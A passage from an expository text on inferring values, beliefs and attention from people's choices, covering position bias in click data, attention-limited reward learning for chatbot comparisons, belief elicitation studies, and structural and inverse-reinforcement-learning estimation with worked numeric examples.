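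Abaluck and Adams-Prassl assume that people who consider a plan notice all its relevant features, but the seaweed farmers' experience makes this doubtful. *Stochastic Choice, Limited Attention, and Aggregation over Attributes* (2026) instead models inattention to features. Identifying its parameters requires data in which both the options and the features shown vary. For example, a seller could show people two filters with only their prices, then the same two with only their lifespans. Ordinary sales records rarely include this kind of variation, but an experiment or a website can produce it.

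### Correcting for position in a list

Websites often know more than insurers about what people saw, because they control the order of the items. People look at the top of a list more often than the bottom, so the top items get more clicks even if they are no better. A common correction assumes that people click on an item only if they examine it and find it appealing:

probability of a click = probability of examining that position × appeal of the item.

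Suppose people examine the top item 80% of the time and click on it 24% of the time, and examine a lower item 20% of the time and click on it 10% of the time.

| Item | Examined | Clicked | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top of the list | 80% | 24% | 0.24/0.80 = 0.30 |
| Further down | 20% | 10% | 0.10/0.20 = 0.50 |

The top item gets more than twice as many clicks, but people who examine the lower one are more likely to want it.

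To estimate the examination rates, a website can move items at random. If the top item gets clicks 24% of the time in its usual place and 6% of the time in the lower position, people must examine the lower position a quarter as often, because the item hasn't changed. This gives only the ratio of the two examination rates, which is enough to rank the items. If the top rate is set to 1 and the lower rate to 0.25, the items' appeals are 0.24 and 0.40, in the same proportion as 0.30 and 0.50.

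Joachims, Swaminathan and Schnabel (2016), in *Unbiased Learning-to-Rank with Biased Feedback*, did this on a search engine for scientific articles. For seven days, they swapped the top result with one from a random position among the first 21. They found that users examined the least-examined position about 12% as often as the top one. They then trained a ranking system on ordinary clicks, dividing each click by the examination rate for its position. This system outperformed the engine's hand-built one. In simulations, the corrected system kept improving with more clicks and approached the performance of one trained on complete relevance ratings. A system that ignored position hardly improved, because the extra clicks had the same bias.

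Dividing by a small number magnifies accidental clicks, though. At an examination rate of 2%, one accidental click counts as much as 50 clicks on an item that everyone examines. In the simulations of Joachims and colleagues, the uncorrected system did better when there were few clicks, and setting a minimum examination rate helped. Randomizing can also annoy users. *Unbiased Learning to Rank with Unbiased Propensity Estimation* (2018) argues that shuffling results puts irrelevant ones near the top, and proposes learning the examination rates and the ranking together from ordinary clicks. That avoids randomizing but depends more on the model of clicking. Examination rates may also differ between searches, and one of the models in *Consistent Position Bias Estimation without Online Interventions for Learning-to-Rank* (2018) allows for this.

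People may also click on a top result because they trust the ranking, even if they would not otherwise choose it. *Doubly-Robust Estimation for Correcting Position-Bias in Click Feedback* (2022) accounts for this by including clicks that don't reflect preference in its model. If people who examine the top item and don't want it still click on it a tenth of the time, its 24% click rate implies an appeal of about 0.22 instead of 0.30. Randomly moving items doesn't remove this problem, because an item moved to the top gains trust as well as attention.

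### Comparing two answers

People who rate chatbot answers usually see both answers, but they may not read them closely enough to notice which is better. The standard way to learn from such comparisons is the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each answer a score. It assumes that if p is the probability of choosing one answer over another, the log odds, log(p/(1 − p)), equal the difference between their scores. Under this model, a vote close to 50–50 implies that the answers are about equally good.

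Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, replaces this with

log odds = default + attention × true value difference.

The true value difference is what the rater would find after considering everything relevant. Attention is a number, zero or higher, that plays the same role as β in the Boltzmann model but, unlike β, can vary between comparisons. The default covers anything that influences the vote regardless of the true difference, such as the answers' order or formatting.

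The model is based on rational inattention. Suppose a rater wants to choose the better answer, but each unit of information used takes effort κ. When the rater makes the best trade-off between effort and value, the log odds of choosing one answer, given the facts, equal a default plus 1/κ times the difference in value between the answers. Attention is therefore 1/κ, which is low when checking takes a lot of effort. Xing describes the general model as motivated by this result rather than derived from it, because the model also includes influences such as the order of the answers.

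Two different comparisons can now produce the same vote. With a true difference of 0.1 and attention of 1, the log odds are 0.1, so about 52% of raters choose the better answer. With a true difference of 2 and attention of 0.05, the log odds are also 0.1. The true difference is 20 times as large in the second comparison, but raters mostly miss it. A subtle but dangerous mistake in a fluent answer could easily produce such a vote.

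#### How the standard model can rank the wrong answer first

Xing gives an example with three answers, A, B and C, whose true values are 2, 1 and 0. There is no default, and e is a small positive number. To see how attention might vary, suppose A is a long, thorough answer and C is a long answer with a buried mistake, so comparing them takes work. B is short and plainly states the fact that C gets wrong, which makes C's mistake obvious.

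| Comparison | True difference | Attention | Log odds | Votes for the better answer if e = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1 | e | e | 60% |
| A and C | 2 | e/2 | e | 60% |
| B and C | 1 | 5e | 5e | 88% |

The majority is right every time. But the standard model has to explain all three results with one score per answer. Let C's score be 0 and call the other two a and b. When the log odds are small and each pair gets equally many votes, the best fit minimizes

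(a − b − e)² + (a − e)² + (b − 5e)².

Setting the derivatives to zero gives 2a − b = 2e and 2b − a = 4e, so a = 8e/3 and b = 10e/3. The model ranks B above A, although A is the best answer and beats B in a direct vote.

This happens because the model ranks answers by their total wins when every pair gets the same number of votes. If e is 0.4 and each pair gets 100 votes, A wins about 120 votes and B about 128. B overtakes A because it wins so many votes in its easy comparison with C. More votes would only increase the model's confidence in the wrong ranking.

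If one score per answer could explain the votes, the log odds would sum to zero around any cycle of comparisons. Here, going from A to B, from B to C and back to A gives e + 5e − e = 5e, so no single set of scores fits. If raters had paid equal attention β to every pair, the sum would have been β + β − 2β = 0. But passing this test does not show that the scores reflect true value. If all raters like a familiar format, each answer's format can add to its score, and the votes pass the test even if format outweighs quality.

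#### Why more votes cannot separate value from attention

Changing the statistical model doesn't solve the problem either. Xing proves that any set of true values and any levels of attention can fit any set of votes, if the default for each pair is set to the observed log odds minus attention times the assumed difference in value. If defaults are ruled out, the majority in each pair shows which answer is better, but not by how much. In the example, true values of 10, 1 and 0 would fit as well as 2, 1 and 0 if voters gave less attention to the comparisons that involve A.

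Even finding out which answer is better can take many votes. Suppose the true difference is either 1 or −1, and a researcher wants at most a 5% chance of choosing the wrong sign. Xing's lower bound requires at least 4 votes if attention is 1 and at least 325 if it is 0.1. If attention is zero, no number of votes is enough. This is a reason to be cautious about the common advice to collect more votes on pairs that split evenly, though that advice is sound under the standard model. If raters are not noticing the difference, a few careful judgments may be more useful than hundreds of quick ones.

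### Votes in Chatbot Arena

Xing looked for cycles in data from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two chatbots and vote for the better one. Xing dropped ties and pairs with few votes, which left 15,001 votes on 74 pairs of chatbots. Cycles accounted for 4.2% of the variation in log odds. If each chatbot had a single score, random noise would have produced about 2.5% on average and would have reached 4.2% less than 1% of the time.

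This is good evidence that one score per chatbot doesn't fully explain the votes, but much weaker evidence about attention. The data combine many raters and topics, which can create cycles even if everyone pays full attention. One chatbot may be better at code and another at poetry, and different pairs of chatbots may have received different mixtures of questions. The excess of cycles was largest for coding questions, which are hard to check, but that could be due to chance, and there was no excess for mathematics, which can also be hard to check. Counting ties as half a win for each side weakened the overall finding. The misfit is also small. After correcting for noise, Xing estimates that using a single score loses about 0.0013 bits of information per vote, out of a possible one bit.

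### What response times and gaze add

Since votes alone can't separate attention from value, Xing suggests recording how people reach their decisions. The evidence comes from an earlier experiment in which 25 people made 31,854 choices about which of two bars was closer to a target angle. The experimenters set the angles, so they knew the true difference each time. The effect of a given difference on the log odds was six times as large for some participants as for others. Xing counts this as variation in attention, although eyesight and effort may also have contributed.

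Participants took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally close to the target and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest. A single choice carried almost no information about the size of the difference (0.0001 bits). Its response time carried 0.035 bits, which is still little but can add up over many choices. An extra second spent looking at one bar rather than the other was associated with an increase of 0.91 in the log odds of choosing it, almost as much as one step of real difference. But people may also look longer at a bar because they are already inclined to choose it.

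Response times may be harder to interpret when people rate long answers. In the bar experiment, a quick choice usually meant an easy one, but someone rating two essays may also choose quickly after reading only the opening lines. If raters choose quickly and nearly all agree, the difference was probably obvious. If they choose quickly but split evenly, that suggests nobody read the answers closely. If they take a long time and still split evenly, the answers could be about equally good, or the raters could have looked for a difference and failed to find it.

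### Collecting choices that reveal attention

Anyone who designs how people choose should randomly vary what stands out. A shop can change the order of its filters or the features on the label, and a chatbot developer can highlight the passage where two answers disagree. If highlighting raises one answer's share of the vote from 52% to 75%, the original near-tie probably did not mean that people found the answers almost equal.

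Highlighting can also push people toward whichever answer contains the highlight, which would change the default rather than attention. To separate these effects, a researcher can include some pairs whose better answer is known, and highlight a passage in the better answer half the time and in the worse answer the other half. Greater attention should move votes toward the better answer in both cases, whereas a push would move them toward the highlighted answer.

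The records should include which options appeared, in what order, which ones people opened and how long they spent on each. Abaluck and Adams-Prassl recommend treating search logs and eye-tracking as clues to what people considered, not as direct measures of it, since people can look at something without weighing it. Asking people afterward what they noticed also helps, as Hanna and colleagues did with pod size.

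Unless there is evidence that the raters knew how the options differed, a near-even vote may reflect a lack of attention. The next step is to give some raters more time or point out the differences, and see whether the vote changes. This can reveal only differences that someone thought to point out. If the vote stays even among raters who can correctly describe the main differences, it is much more reasonable to conclude that they value the options about equally.

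## Measuring beliefs instead of assuming them

The doubting household in the filter example would turn the filter down even with a loan, an insurance policy and a reminder, because it expects the filter not to work. An observer who wants to know how much that household values clean water has to find out what it believes, because its purchases reflect both its values and its beliefs.

Suppose someone will pay at most 5 dollars for something they believe has a probability p of bringing them a benefit worth B dollars. Leaving aside limits on cash and attention and attitudes to risk, we can infer only that p × B = 5. The person might give a 50-dollar benefit a probability of 0.1, or a 10-dollar benefit a probability of 0.5. If two people with these different beliefs and values learn from a source they trust that the probability is 0.9, the first will pay up to 45 dollars and the second up to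 9. Dividing the change in price by the change in belief gives the value of the benefit, which is 40/0.8 = 50 dollars for the first person and 4/0.4 = 10 dollars for the second.

People seldom believe everything they hear, though. If the first person ends up with a belief of 0.5 instead of 0.9, they will pay 25 dollars, and an observer who assumes they fully accepted the news will estimate the benefit at about 28 dollars. A researcher who informs people should therefore also ask them what they now believe.

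### Bets and the value of a dollar

Economists have traditionally inferred beliefs from bets. Someone who would pay up to 1 dollar for a ticket worth 10 dollars if the filter works seems to think the probability that it works is 0.1. This method, which goes back to the statistician Leonard Savage, among others, assumes that utility does not depend on the state, so a dollar is worth as much to the person whether the filter works or fails. But a parent whose filter has failed may need the dollar more, to pay for medicine.

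Tsakas (2023), in *Belief identification by proxy*, explains why choices alone cannot test this assumption. A person's expected utility is the sum, over all possible states, of the state's probability times the utility of what they get in that state. An observer can replace the true probabilities μ with any others, μ′, that give every state a positive probability, and multiply the utility in each state by μ/μ′. Every product of probability and utility stays the same, and so does every choice, as in the p × B problem.

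In Tsakas's example, a woman's husband is paralyzed and may or may not recover. She is indifferent about buying insurance that costs 10,000 dollars and pays 100,000 if he stays paralyzed. If a dollar is worth the same to her either way, she must think he has a 90% chance of recovering. But she would value money more if he recovered and they could spend it together. If she would value it nine times as much, she must think his chance is 50%, and if 81 times as much, 10%.

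In a letter to the economist Robert Aumann, Savage admitted that the difficulty was serious but said he would put up with it for lack of a better approach. That was reasonable for someone who wanted to predict bets, since all these readings predict the same insurance purchases. But they differ on whether the woman will book a vacation for next summer and on how much she values her husband's recovery.

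Manski argued in *Measuring Expectations* (2004) that economists should ask people for their probabilities and use the answers to test or replace assumptions about what those people expect. The usual assumption, rational expectations, is especially doubtful for choices like staying in school. Economists with large data sets find it hard to estimate how much schooling raises earnings, so teenagers are unlikely to have the right figure.

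### Boys who left school in the Dominican Republic

For *The (Perceived) Returns to Education and the Demand for Schooling*, Jensen (2010) interviewed 2,250 boys in 2001, during their last year of compulsory school. Only 25 to 30% of young people in their country finished secondary school. Each boy estimated what he would earn at age 30 to 40 if he stopped now, and what he would earn if he finished secondary school. The boys expected an average gap of 329 pesos a month, and about 42% expected no gap. In a household survey, the gap in earnings among men of that age was 1,299 pesos a month.

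Jensen worked out what these figures imply for someone who discounts the future by 5% a year. On the measured earnings, finishing secondary school raises lifetime income by more than 15%, even after its costs are subtracted. On the boys' own estimates, leaving now gives 11% more than finishing, even if school is free. So a boy with average beliefs could be fairly patient, care only about money and still leave. An observer who assumed that the boys knew the true earnings would probably conclude that those who left were impatient or disliked school.

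A boy might also have expected little from school because of something he knew about his own situation, such as that his school was bad or that employers would discriminate against him. Jensen therefore asked the boys what they thought other men across the country earned. The perceived gap was even smaller, 287 pesos, which suggests that the boys did not know what jobs paid. More than 70% said they learned about earnings mainly from people they knew in their community.

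At a randomly chosen half of the schools, the interviewer told the boys the measured earnings at the end of the interview. Four to six months later, these boys expected a much larger earnings gain from secondary school than the others did, and over the next four years they completed an average of 0.20 more years of school. The effect was 0.33 years among the least poor students and zero among the poorest, although both groups had raised their estimates by the same amount.

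The result for the poorest boys does not show that their beliefs were irrelevant, because a boy whose family can't pay for school will leave no matter how much he thinks it is worth. Correcting his belief can have an effect only once his family can afford school. J-PAL's *Impact of Information on the Returns to Education*, a research network's summary of the experiment, also suggests that programs to reduce the cost of schooling may be needed alongside information.

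Wrong beliefs also explain only part of why the boys left school. Among those who were told nothing about earnings, expecting secondary school to add another 1,000 pesos a month was associated with a nine-percentage-point higher chance of finishing it. Raising expected earnings by that 1,000 pesos would close the gap between perceived and measured returns, yet about 70% of students did not finish.

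### Tastes and beliefs in the choice of a college major

Jensen's experiment shows that beliefs affected schooling, but it does not measure how much the boys liked school. *Determinants of College Major Choice* (Wiswall and Zafar, 2011) uses a similar experiment to estimate tastes as well. Wiswall and Zafar asked undergraduates at New York University what they would expect to earn with each major, how good they thought they were at it, and how likely they were to graduate in it. The students then saw accurate figures for the population and answered again.

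A simplified version of the model has two majors and one belief:

log odds of choosing economics over history = taste for economics over history + θ × expected earnings advantage of economics,

where θ measures how much earnings matter. If the information changes what students expect but not what they enjoy, the taste term is the same in both rounds, and subtracting one round from the other removes it.

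Suppose a student first expects economics to pay 10,000 dollars a year more than history, and reports a 20% chance of choosing economics. After seeing earnings figures, the student expects an advantage of 30,000 dollars and raises that chance to 25%. The log odds of choosing economics have risen from −1.39 to −1.10, or by about 0.14 for each 10,000 dollars. Subtracting the effect of the first 10,000 dollars from the original log odds gives −1.53, which measures the student's taste for economics apart from pay. With equal pay, the student would still choose economics about 18% of the time, so this student's preference for history has little to do with money.

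Asking many students only once would overstate the role of earnings. Students tend to expect higher earnings in the subjects they like, so some of the effect of taste would look like an effect of earnings in a comparison between students. Wiswall and Zafar found that this bias was large. In their full model, which also includes risk, ability, work and marriage, tastes were the dominant factor, and a 10% rise in expected earnings in a major raised the probability of choosing it by less than 1% of its original level.

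However, "taste" here means whatever the measured beliefs do not explain, including the cost of changing majors. It played a much larger role for juniors than for freshmen and sophomores, which Wiswall and Zafar attribute to the rise in that cost. If a junior stays in history because switching would mean an extra year of tuition, the model counts that constraint as a taste. The study also relies on what students said they would probably do, since most had not yet graduated.

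The information was still useful. Wiswall and Zafar estimate that the average change in plans was worth as much to students as a 5.6 to 6.4% rise in earnings. This is a gain in what students expected, before anyone knew how their careers would turn out.

### Husbands who misjudged other men

People also act on beliefs about what others think. In *Misperceived Social Norms* (2020), Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott studied young married men in Saudi Arabia, where relatively few women worked outside the home. The great majority of these men privately supported women doing so, but they substantially underestimated how many similar men agreed with them. Someone who looked only at how few women worked could easily have concluded that husbands opposed it.

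The researchers told a randomly chosen group of the men how widespread the support was. These men became more willing to sign their wives up for a job-matching service, although it meant giving up a gift card. Months later, their wives were more likely to have applied and interviewed for a job outside the home.

The mistake can hide a husband's own view. Suppose he values his wife's job at 20 dollars a week, but embarrassment lowers that value by 5 dollars for every 10% of his neighbors he thinks disapprove. If he thinks 60% disapprove, the job is worth −10 dollars to him overall and he opposes it. If he learns that only 10% do, it is worth 15 dollars and he supports it. His view of women's work and his dislike of embarrassment are the same in both cases.

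That dislike is also a preference, and an observer has to decide whether to count it. The experiment is good evidence that a mistaken belief was holding some husbands back. It is weaker evidence about what their wives wanted, because a wife who did not apply for a job may not have wanted one or may have been deferring to her husband.

### Asking for a probability

Jensen did not ask the boys for probabilities because field tests showed that their age and limited arithmetic made detailed questions impractical. Even when asked simple questions, about 10% gave no answer or said they didn't know. Jensen left girls out because most of those in focus groups would not estimate their earnings, saying they would never work.

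Researchers have since made progress by using physical objects to help people express how likely they think something is, and Jensen cites a review of these methods by Delavande, Giné and McKenzie (2008). An interviewer might give someone ten beans and two plates, one for "the filter works" and one for "it doesn't", and ask them to put more beans on the plate for the statement that seems more likely. With more plates, the method can also show how uncertain someone is about next year's harvest or income. To check that the person has understood, the interviewer can ask how likely it is to rain within two days and then within two weeks. The second answer should have at least as many beans as the first.

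Another method, which Attanasio and Kaufmann used in Mexico, needs only one probability. They asked young people for the lowest and highest amounts they might earn, and then for the chance of earning more than the midpoint. Someone who says 2,000 to 6,000 pesos, with a 30% chance of more than 4,000, has an expected income of about 3,600 pesos if the amounts within each half are equally likely.

Rounding causes the most trouble when probabilities are small. One bean out of ten could mean any probability from 0.05 to 0.15. If the person will pay 5 dollars, the benefit could be worth anything from 33 to 100 dollars. Five beans could mean 0.45 to 0.55, which puts the benefit between 9 and 11 dollars. So the estimates are least precise for the people who doubt the product most, whose values an observer is also most likely to misjudge. Using more beans helps if people can tell the difference between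 one bean and two. Five beans needs a follow-up question, because "fifty-fifty" is a common way of saying "I don't know".

Paying for accuracy gives people a reason to think. Suppose the payment falls by the square of the error, so that someone who reports q loses (1 − q)² if the event happens and q² if it doesn't. Someone who believes the probability is p expects to lose

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q²,

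which is smallest when q = p. Cautious people may still report something closer to 0.5, because that makes the payment more certain. Paying in chances of winning a fixed prize, instead of in money, removes this temptation. But neither version works if the person cares about the event itself. The woman in Tsakas's example who gives her husband a 10% chance, and values money 81 times as much if he recovers, would do best by reporting 90%. For distant outcomes, such as what a 14-year-old will earn at 35, the payment would also come too late to matter much.

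People may also adjust their beliefs to fit what they have already done or can't avoid. Jensen calls one form of this "sour grapes": a boy who wants to stay in school but can't afford it might say that school doesn't pay. A household without money for a filter might likewise say that filters don't work. An observer who accepted that answer would blame the belief for a choice caused by lack of money. Asking people before they decide reduces the problem, though many already know what they can afford. Giving information to people chosen at random is a better safeguard. Correcting the boys' low estimates kept more of them in school, which should not have happened if the estimates were only excuses.

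### Asking about something the person has no stake in

Tsakas solves the wife's problem by asking about a second event, called a *proxy*, which is related to the first but doesn't matter to her once she knows how the first turned out. Suppose her husband is in a trial of a drug that may help him recover. He has a 50% chance of getting the drug rather than a placebo, and nobody tells her which he gets. Once she knows whether he has recovered, she has no reason to care which he took, so the researcher can pay her for accurate answers about the drug without her love for her husband distorting them.

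1. The researcher asks how likely it is that he got the drug, supposing that he recovers. She says 0.80.
2. The researcher asks the same question, supposing that he stays paralyzed. She says 0.40.
3. Her overall probability that he got the drug has to be 0.50, because she knows how the trial works. If x is her probability that he recovers, then 0.80x + 0.40(1 − x) = 0.50, so x = 0.25.
4. This 0.25 includes the chance that the drug helps him. To remove it, the researcher works out her probability for each combination, as in the table below.
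5. The placebo has a total probability of 0.50, and he recovers in 0.05 of it. Her belief that he would recover without the drug is therefore 0.05/0.50, or 0.10.

| | Recovers | Stays paralyzed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Placebo | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| Total | 0.25 | 0.75 | 1.00 |

Because we know her belief, we can infer from her insurance choice that she values money 81 times as much if he recovers as if he doesn't.

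The proxy must meet four conditions. Once the main event is settled, the person must not care how the proxy turns out, so a drug with unpleasant side effects would not work. Some outcome of the proxy must leave the original belief unchanged, as the placebo does. The person must accept the stated odds of the proxy. Finally, she must believe that the proxy is related to the main event. If she thought the drug was useless, she would give the same answer to both questions, and x could be anything.

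Tsakas suggests alternatives for when a trial is not available. A researcher could tell the woman that somebody has predicted her husband's recovery, and that this person is equally likely to be an expert or a charlatan. A charlatan's prediction would not change her belief, so it serves the same purpose as the placebo.

The answers need to be precise. If the woman said 0.45 instead of 0.40 in step 2, the final estimate would fall from 0.10 to about 0.06, and if she said 0.35, it would rise to 0.13. The questions also require her to reason backward from recovery to treatment, which many people find hard. Someone who struggles to divide ten beans between two plates will probably struggle more with these questions. An earlier version of the paper, *Belief identification with state-dependent utilities* (Tsakas, 2022), proposes correcting for errors in how people update their beliefs, but this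 takes extra data on each person's errors. The method seems better suited to educated people with strong feelings about an outcome, such as voters predicting an election, than to people in a poor village answering a survey about water filters.

### Inferring beliefs when the goal is known

If an observer knows that a benefit is worth 50 dollars to someone who will pay at most 5 dollars for a chance at it, that person must believe the chance is 0.1. The observer can then compare that belief with how often people actually get the benefit. *Dynamic Random Subjective Expected Utility* (Duraj, 2018) applies a more general version of this method to an employer who hires one group more often than another. The employer may wrongly expect the other group to do worse, or may dislike hiring from it, and hiring rates alone don't distinguish these explanations. But an observer who sees the employer choose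 among many different sets of options can infer both beliefs and tastes, and can then compare the beliefs with how the people hired perform. This needs far more data than most employers produce.

Sport provides plenty of data and a goal that seems obvious. *Disequilibrium Play in Tennis* (Anderson, Rosen and colleagues, 2024) assumes that professional tennis players serve to win. A player can serve to the opponent's left, right or body, and has to vary the direction to stay unpredictable. But if one direction gave a better chance of winning, the player should use it more until the opponent adjusted and the advantage disappeared. So a player who mixes all three should have the same chance of winning with each.

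For ten pairings of top male players, Anderson and colleagues estimated one set of probabilities from what happened to the serves and another by finding the beliefs that would make the player's choices sensible. If players judged their chances correctly, the two sets would match, but in most pairings they did not. Rafael Nadal, for example, won 71% of the games in which he served to Novak Djokovic. In the model where he plans ahead for the whole game, the beliefs that best explain his choices imply that he would win only 65%. The researchers estimate that he could have won 91.5% with the best choice of serve directions.

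That last figure assumes that Djokovic would not adapt, and he surely would. The inferred beliefs also depend on how far ahead players are assumed to plan, so inferring beliefs requires a model of how people choose even when their goal is known. The model of a player who thinks about the whole game fit best for only one of the ten pairings. Models of players who look no further than the current point or serve usually fit better, and they imply beliefs closer to the truth.

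In *Expertise, gender, and equilibrium play*, however, Gauriot, Page and Wooders (2023) analyzed nearly half a million serves and found that men's win rates were very close to what the theory predicts. Anderson and colleagues think that such studies miss differences in win rates because they group serves together regardless of which serves came before. When they ignored earlier serves in their own data, they found unequal chances of winning the point in only two of the ten pairings, compared with nine when they took earlier serves into account.

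Even what players want is open to dispute. *Process Utility in High-Stakes Competition* (Dupuy, 2026) uses data from the same project but assumes that players judge their chances correctly and choose perfectly. Dupuy looks at how much risk players take with their serves, since a safer serve is more likely to land in but less likely to win the point outright. Many players serve more safely than they would if they only wanted to win, so Dupuy infers that they enjoy winning long exchanges. The estimated taste for long exchanges is positive for 119 of 151 players and statistically significant for 76 of those. Without this taste, the share of points that players win on their serve would be about 0.4 percentage points higher.

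The two studies are about different decisions, so both could be right. A player might misjudge where to serve and also enjoy a long rally. But neither study measured what players believed, and a player who overestimates the danger of missing a risky serve would behave just like one who enjoys rallies. Showing players their actual chances with safer and riskier serves would help distinguish the two. Players who had misjudged the danger should then take more risks, while those who enjoy rallies would have less reason to change.

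## Estimating values, beliefs and constraints together

The two tennis studies each held one half of the explanation fixed to estimate the other, so any error in the fixed half ended up in the estimate. Structural estimation instead estimates values, beliefs and constraints together from the same data. It still needs assumptions, but researchers have to write them down, which makes it easier to see what data could replace them.

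### A filter experiment with four groups

Researchers usually work in five steps. They write down the decision problem, decide what to fix or measure outside the model, find something that changes only one part of the problem, estimate the unknowns, and simulate what people would do in new circumstances. A hypothetical experiment with the 10-dollar water filter is small enough to work through by hand.

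The decision problem fits on one line:

log odds of buying = θ × belief − λ × price.

Here θ is how much a household values a working filter, and belief is the probability the household assigns to the filter working. λ is how much it hurts to give up a dollar now, which is greater when cash is short. The researchers know the price and ask households about their beliefs, so they don't have to estimate either. They also assume that households have no other reason to buy or refuse.

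Next they need variation, so they show a demonstration to a randomly chosen half of the households and, separately, offer a loan to a randomly chosen half. Households that see the demonstration then put the probability that the filter works at 0.8, compared with 0.2 among the rest. The demonstration should change beliefs but not λ, and the loan should change λ but not beliefs. The log odds of buying in the four groups are as follows.

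| | Belief 0.2 | Belief 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| No loan | −2 (12% buy) | 1 (73% buy) |
| Loan | 0 (50% buy) | 3 (95% buy) |

Among households without a loan, raising the belief by 0.6 raises the log odds by 3, so θ = 3/0.6 = 5. The first cell then gives −2 = 5 × 0.2 − 10λ, so λ = 0.3. For households with a loan, 0 = 5 × 0.2 − 10λ, so λ = 0.1. There are four observations and three unknowns, which leaves one observation to test the model. The model fits it, because the demonstration also raises the log odds by 3 among households with a loan.

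Dividing θ by λ converts the value of a working filter into dollars. The result is 50 dollars for a household with a loan and about 17 dollars for one without. Because θ is the same for both, the difference comes entirely from λ, which reflects how hard it is for a household to give up cash.

An observer who saw only the first cell would badly misjudge how much households value a working filter. Suppose the filter works eight times in ten, and the observer assumes that households know this. The observer also takes λ = 0.1 from a study of people with easy credit. Solving −2 = 0.8θ − 1 gives θ = −1.25, so households appear willing to pay to avoid a working filter.

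This mistake could matter if a charity considered giving filters away, which would remove the price term. In simulation, the full model predicts that 73% of the doubting households would take a free filter, while the observer's model predicts 27%. A charity that relied on the observer's model might well drop the idea.

Rawat and Rust compare simulation to crash testing, using a model of the Danish car market as their example. Denmark had taxed new cars so heavily for so long that past data could hardly show what a lower tax would do. Gillingham and colleagues estimated what car buyers wanted under the high tax, then simulated other taxes. They found that a lower tax on new cars and a higher one on gas could make most Danes better off, raise more revenue and cut carbon dioxide emissions. Structural models are most useful for predicting the effects of untried policies like this one, but their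 errors are also hardest to catch in these cases because there are no observed results to check them against.

### Choices that affect later choices

The filter that needs a new cartridge every month is harder to analyze, because this month's choice affects next month's water. Let Q(s,a) be the total value of taking action a in state s, including everything that follows, and V(s) the expected value of being in state s. With rewards measured so that β is 1,

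Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ Σ p(s′|s,a) V(s′),

V(s) = log Σ exp Q(s,a),

where the first sum runs over next states and the second over actions. The Boltzmann model, which economists call the logit formula, then gives the probability of choosing a:

P(a|s) = exp Q(s,a) / Σ exp Q(s,a′).

Suppose an observer knows that a cartridge costs 4 dollars and that γ is 0.9, but doesn't know the value v that the household places on a month of clean water. The nested fixed point method, which John Rust developed to study bus engines, estimates v in four steps.

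1. Guess v.
2. Solve the household's problem for that guess. Start with any values for V, use them to calculate Q, use Q to calculate a new V, and repeat until the numbers stop changing. This is the fixed point.
3. Use the logit formula to calculate how probable the household's actual choices would be.
4. Try other guesses until the actual choices are as probable as possible.

If v is 5, paying has an advantage of 0.9 × 5 − 4 = 0.5, and the model predicts that the household pays in 62% of months. The prediction rises to 80% if v is 6 and 91% if v is 7. The household actually pays in 80% of months, so the best estimate of v is 6.

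The method is slow because it solves the whole problem again for every guess. The work in each round of the standard fast solution grows with the cube of the number of states, so doubling the number of states multiplies the work by about eight.

Hotz and Miller's two-step method, from 1993, avoids most of this. It uses the household's observed behavior to predict what the household will do later. First, the observer records how often the household pays, which is 80% whether its water is clean or dirty, so the log odds are 1.39. The observer then works out what each action leads to if the household carries on like this. Paying costs 4 dollars now and brings one more month of clean water, and after that nothing differs, because the household is equally likely to pay either way. So 1.39 = 0.9v − 4, and v is just under 6. (In general the second step also needs a correction for the unexplained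 part of each choice, but here it cancels.)

The recorded frequencies may be inaccurate, especially for rare situations, and their errors carry over into the estimate of v. Aguirregabiria and Mira proposed using the estimated v to recalculate the choice probabilities, using those probabilities to estimate v again, and repeating these steps. They showed that if the estimates converge, the result is the same as the estimate from maximizing the probability of the choices by Rust's method.

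Both methods find v only because the observer assumed that the household cares about nothing but clean water and money. As the earlier example of reward shaping showed, a household that enjoyed buying cartridges would behave identically, so only the assumed form of the reward rules it out.

### The same model in machine learning

Ziebart and colleagues arrived at the logit formula in a different way, using a method called maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, which they introduced in 2008 and adapted in 2010 to settings where chance affects what each action leads to. The method finds the least predictable behavior that still matches what the person does on average, such as how many months of clean water a household gets and how many cartridges it buys. Entropy measures how unpredictable a choice is. If q(a) is the probability of choosing action a, entropy is −Σ q(a) log q(a), which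 is zero when one action is certain and largest when all are equally likely.

Kang proves the equivalence with dynamic discrete choice step by step. In the economists' version, each action gets a random bonus or penalty every period, which the person sees and the observer doesn't. If these shocks follow a particular bell-like distribution called the Gumbel, the chance that an action comes out best is exactly the logit formula, and the expected value of the best action is log Σ exp Q. In the machine-learning version there are no shocks. The person chooses probabilities to maximize

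Σ q(a)Q(a) + entropy.

Setting the derivative to zero, with the condition that the probabilities sum to 1, gives Q(a) − log q(a) = constant. So q(a) is proportional to exp Q(a), which is the same logit formula as before, and the maximum is again log Σ exp Q. Since both versions assign the same value to each state, they also give the same probabilities for every earlier choice, so no record of states and actions can distinguish them.

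The two estimation methods are also equivalent. When economists maximize the probability of the observed choices, they adjust v until the model predicts as much clean water as the household actually got, with later months discounted. Ziebart and colleagues started from this same matching condition.

The two versions can still disagree about what is good for the household. Suppose the town signs it up for automatic cartridge deliveries, so that it pays every month. Paying is worth 1.4 dollars more than skipping on average. If the household skips 20% of months for good reasons that the observer can't see, choosing freely is worth log(1 + exp 1.4), or 1.62 dollars a month, and automatic delivery costs it 22 cents. If it skips by mistake, choosing freely is worth only 0.8 × 1.4, or 1.12 dollars, and automatic delivery gains it 28 cents. The entropy version also gives 1.62 dollars, but only by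 assuming that the household enjoys being unpredictable. Rawat and Rust find it unclear why anyone would care about that. They mention a more natural reading, in which entropy reflects the cost of gathering information, but the result they cite covers single choices, not sequences.

The fields also differ in what their models usually include. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) explains that an economist's model specifies preferences, beliefs, constraints and how people's choices fit together. A reinforcement-learning researcher's model consists of a reward function and the probabilities of moving between states. It can include beliefs and constraints, as the transition probabilities the person expects and the actions open to them, but the researcher has to add them explicitly. Rawat and Rust describe newer methods that can handle very large problems because they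 use recorded transitions directly instead of modeling how states change. These methods assume that people expected what the recorded transitions show, so a researcher using them couldn't distinguish a household that doubted the filter from one that knew how well it worked.

### Bed nets and impatience in Odisha

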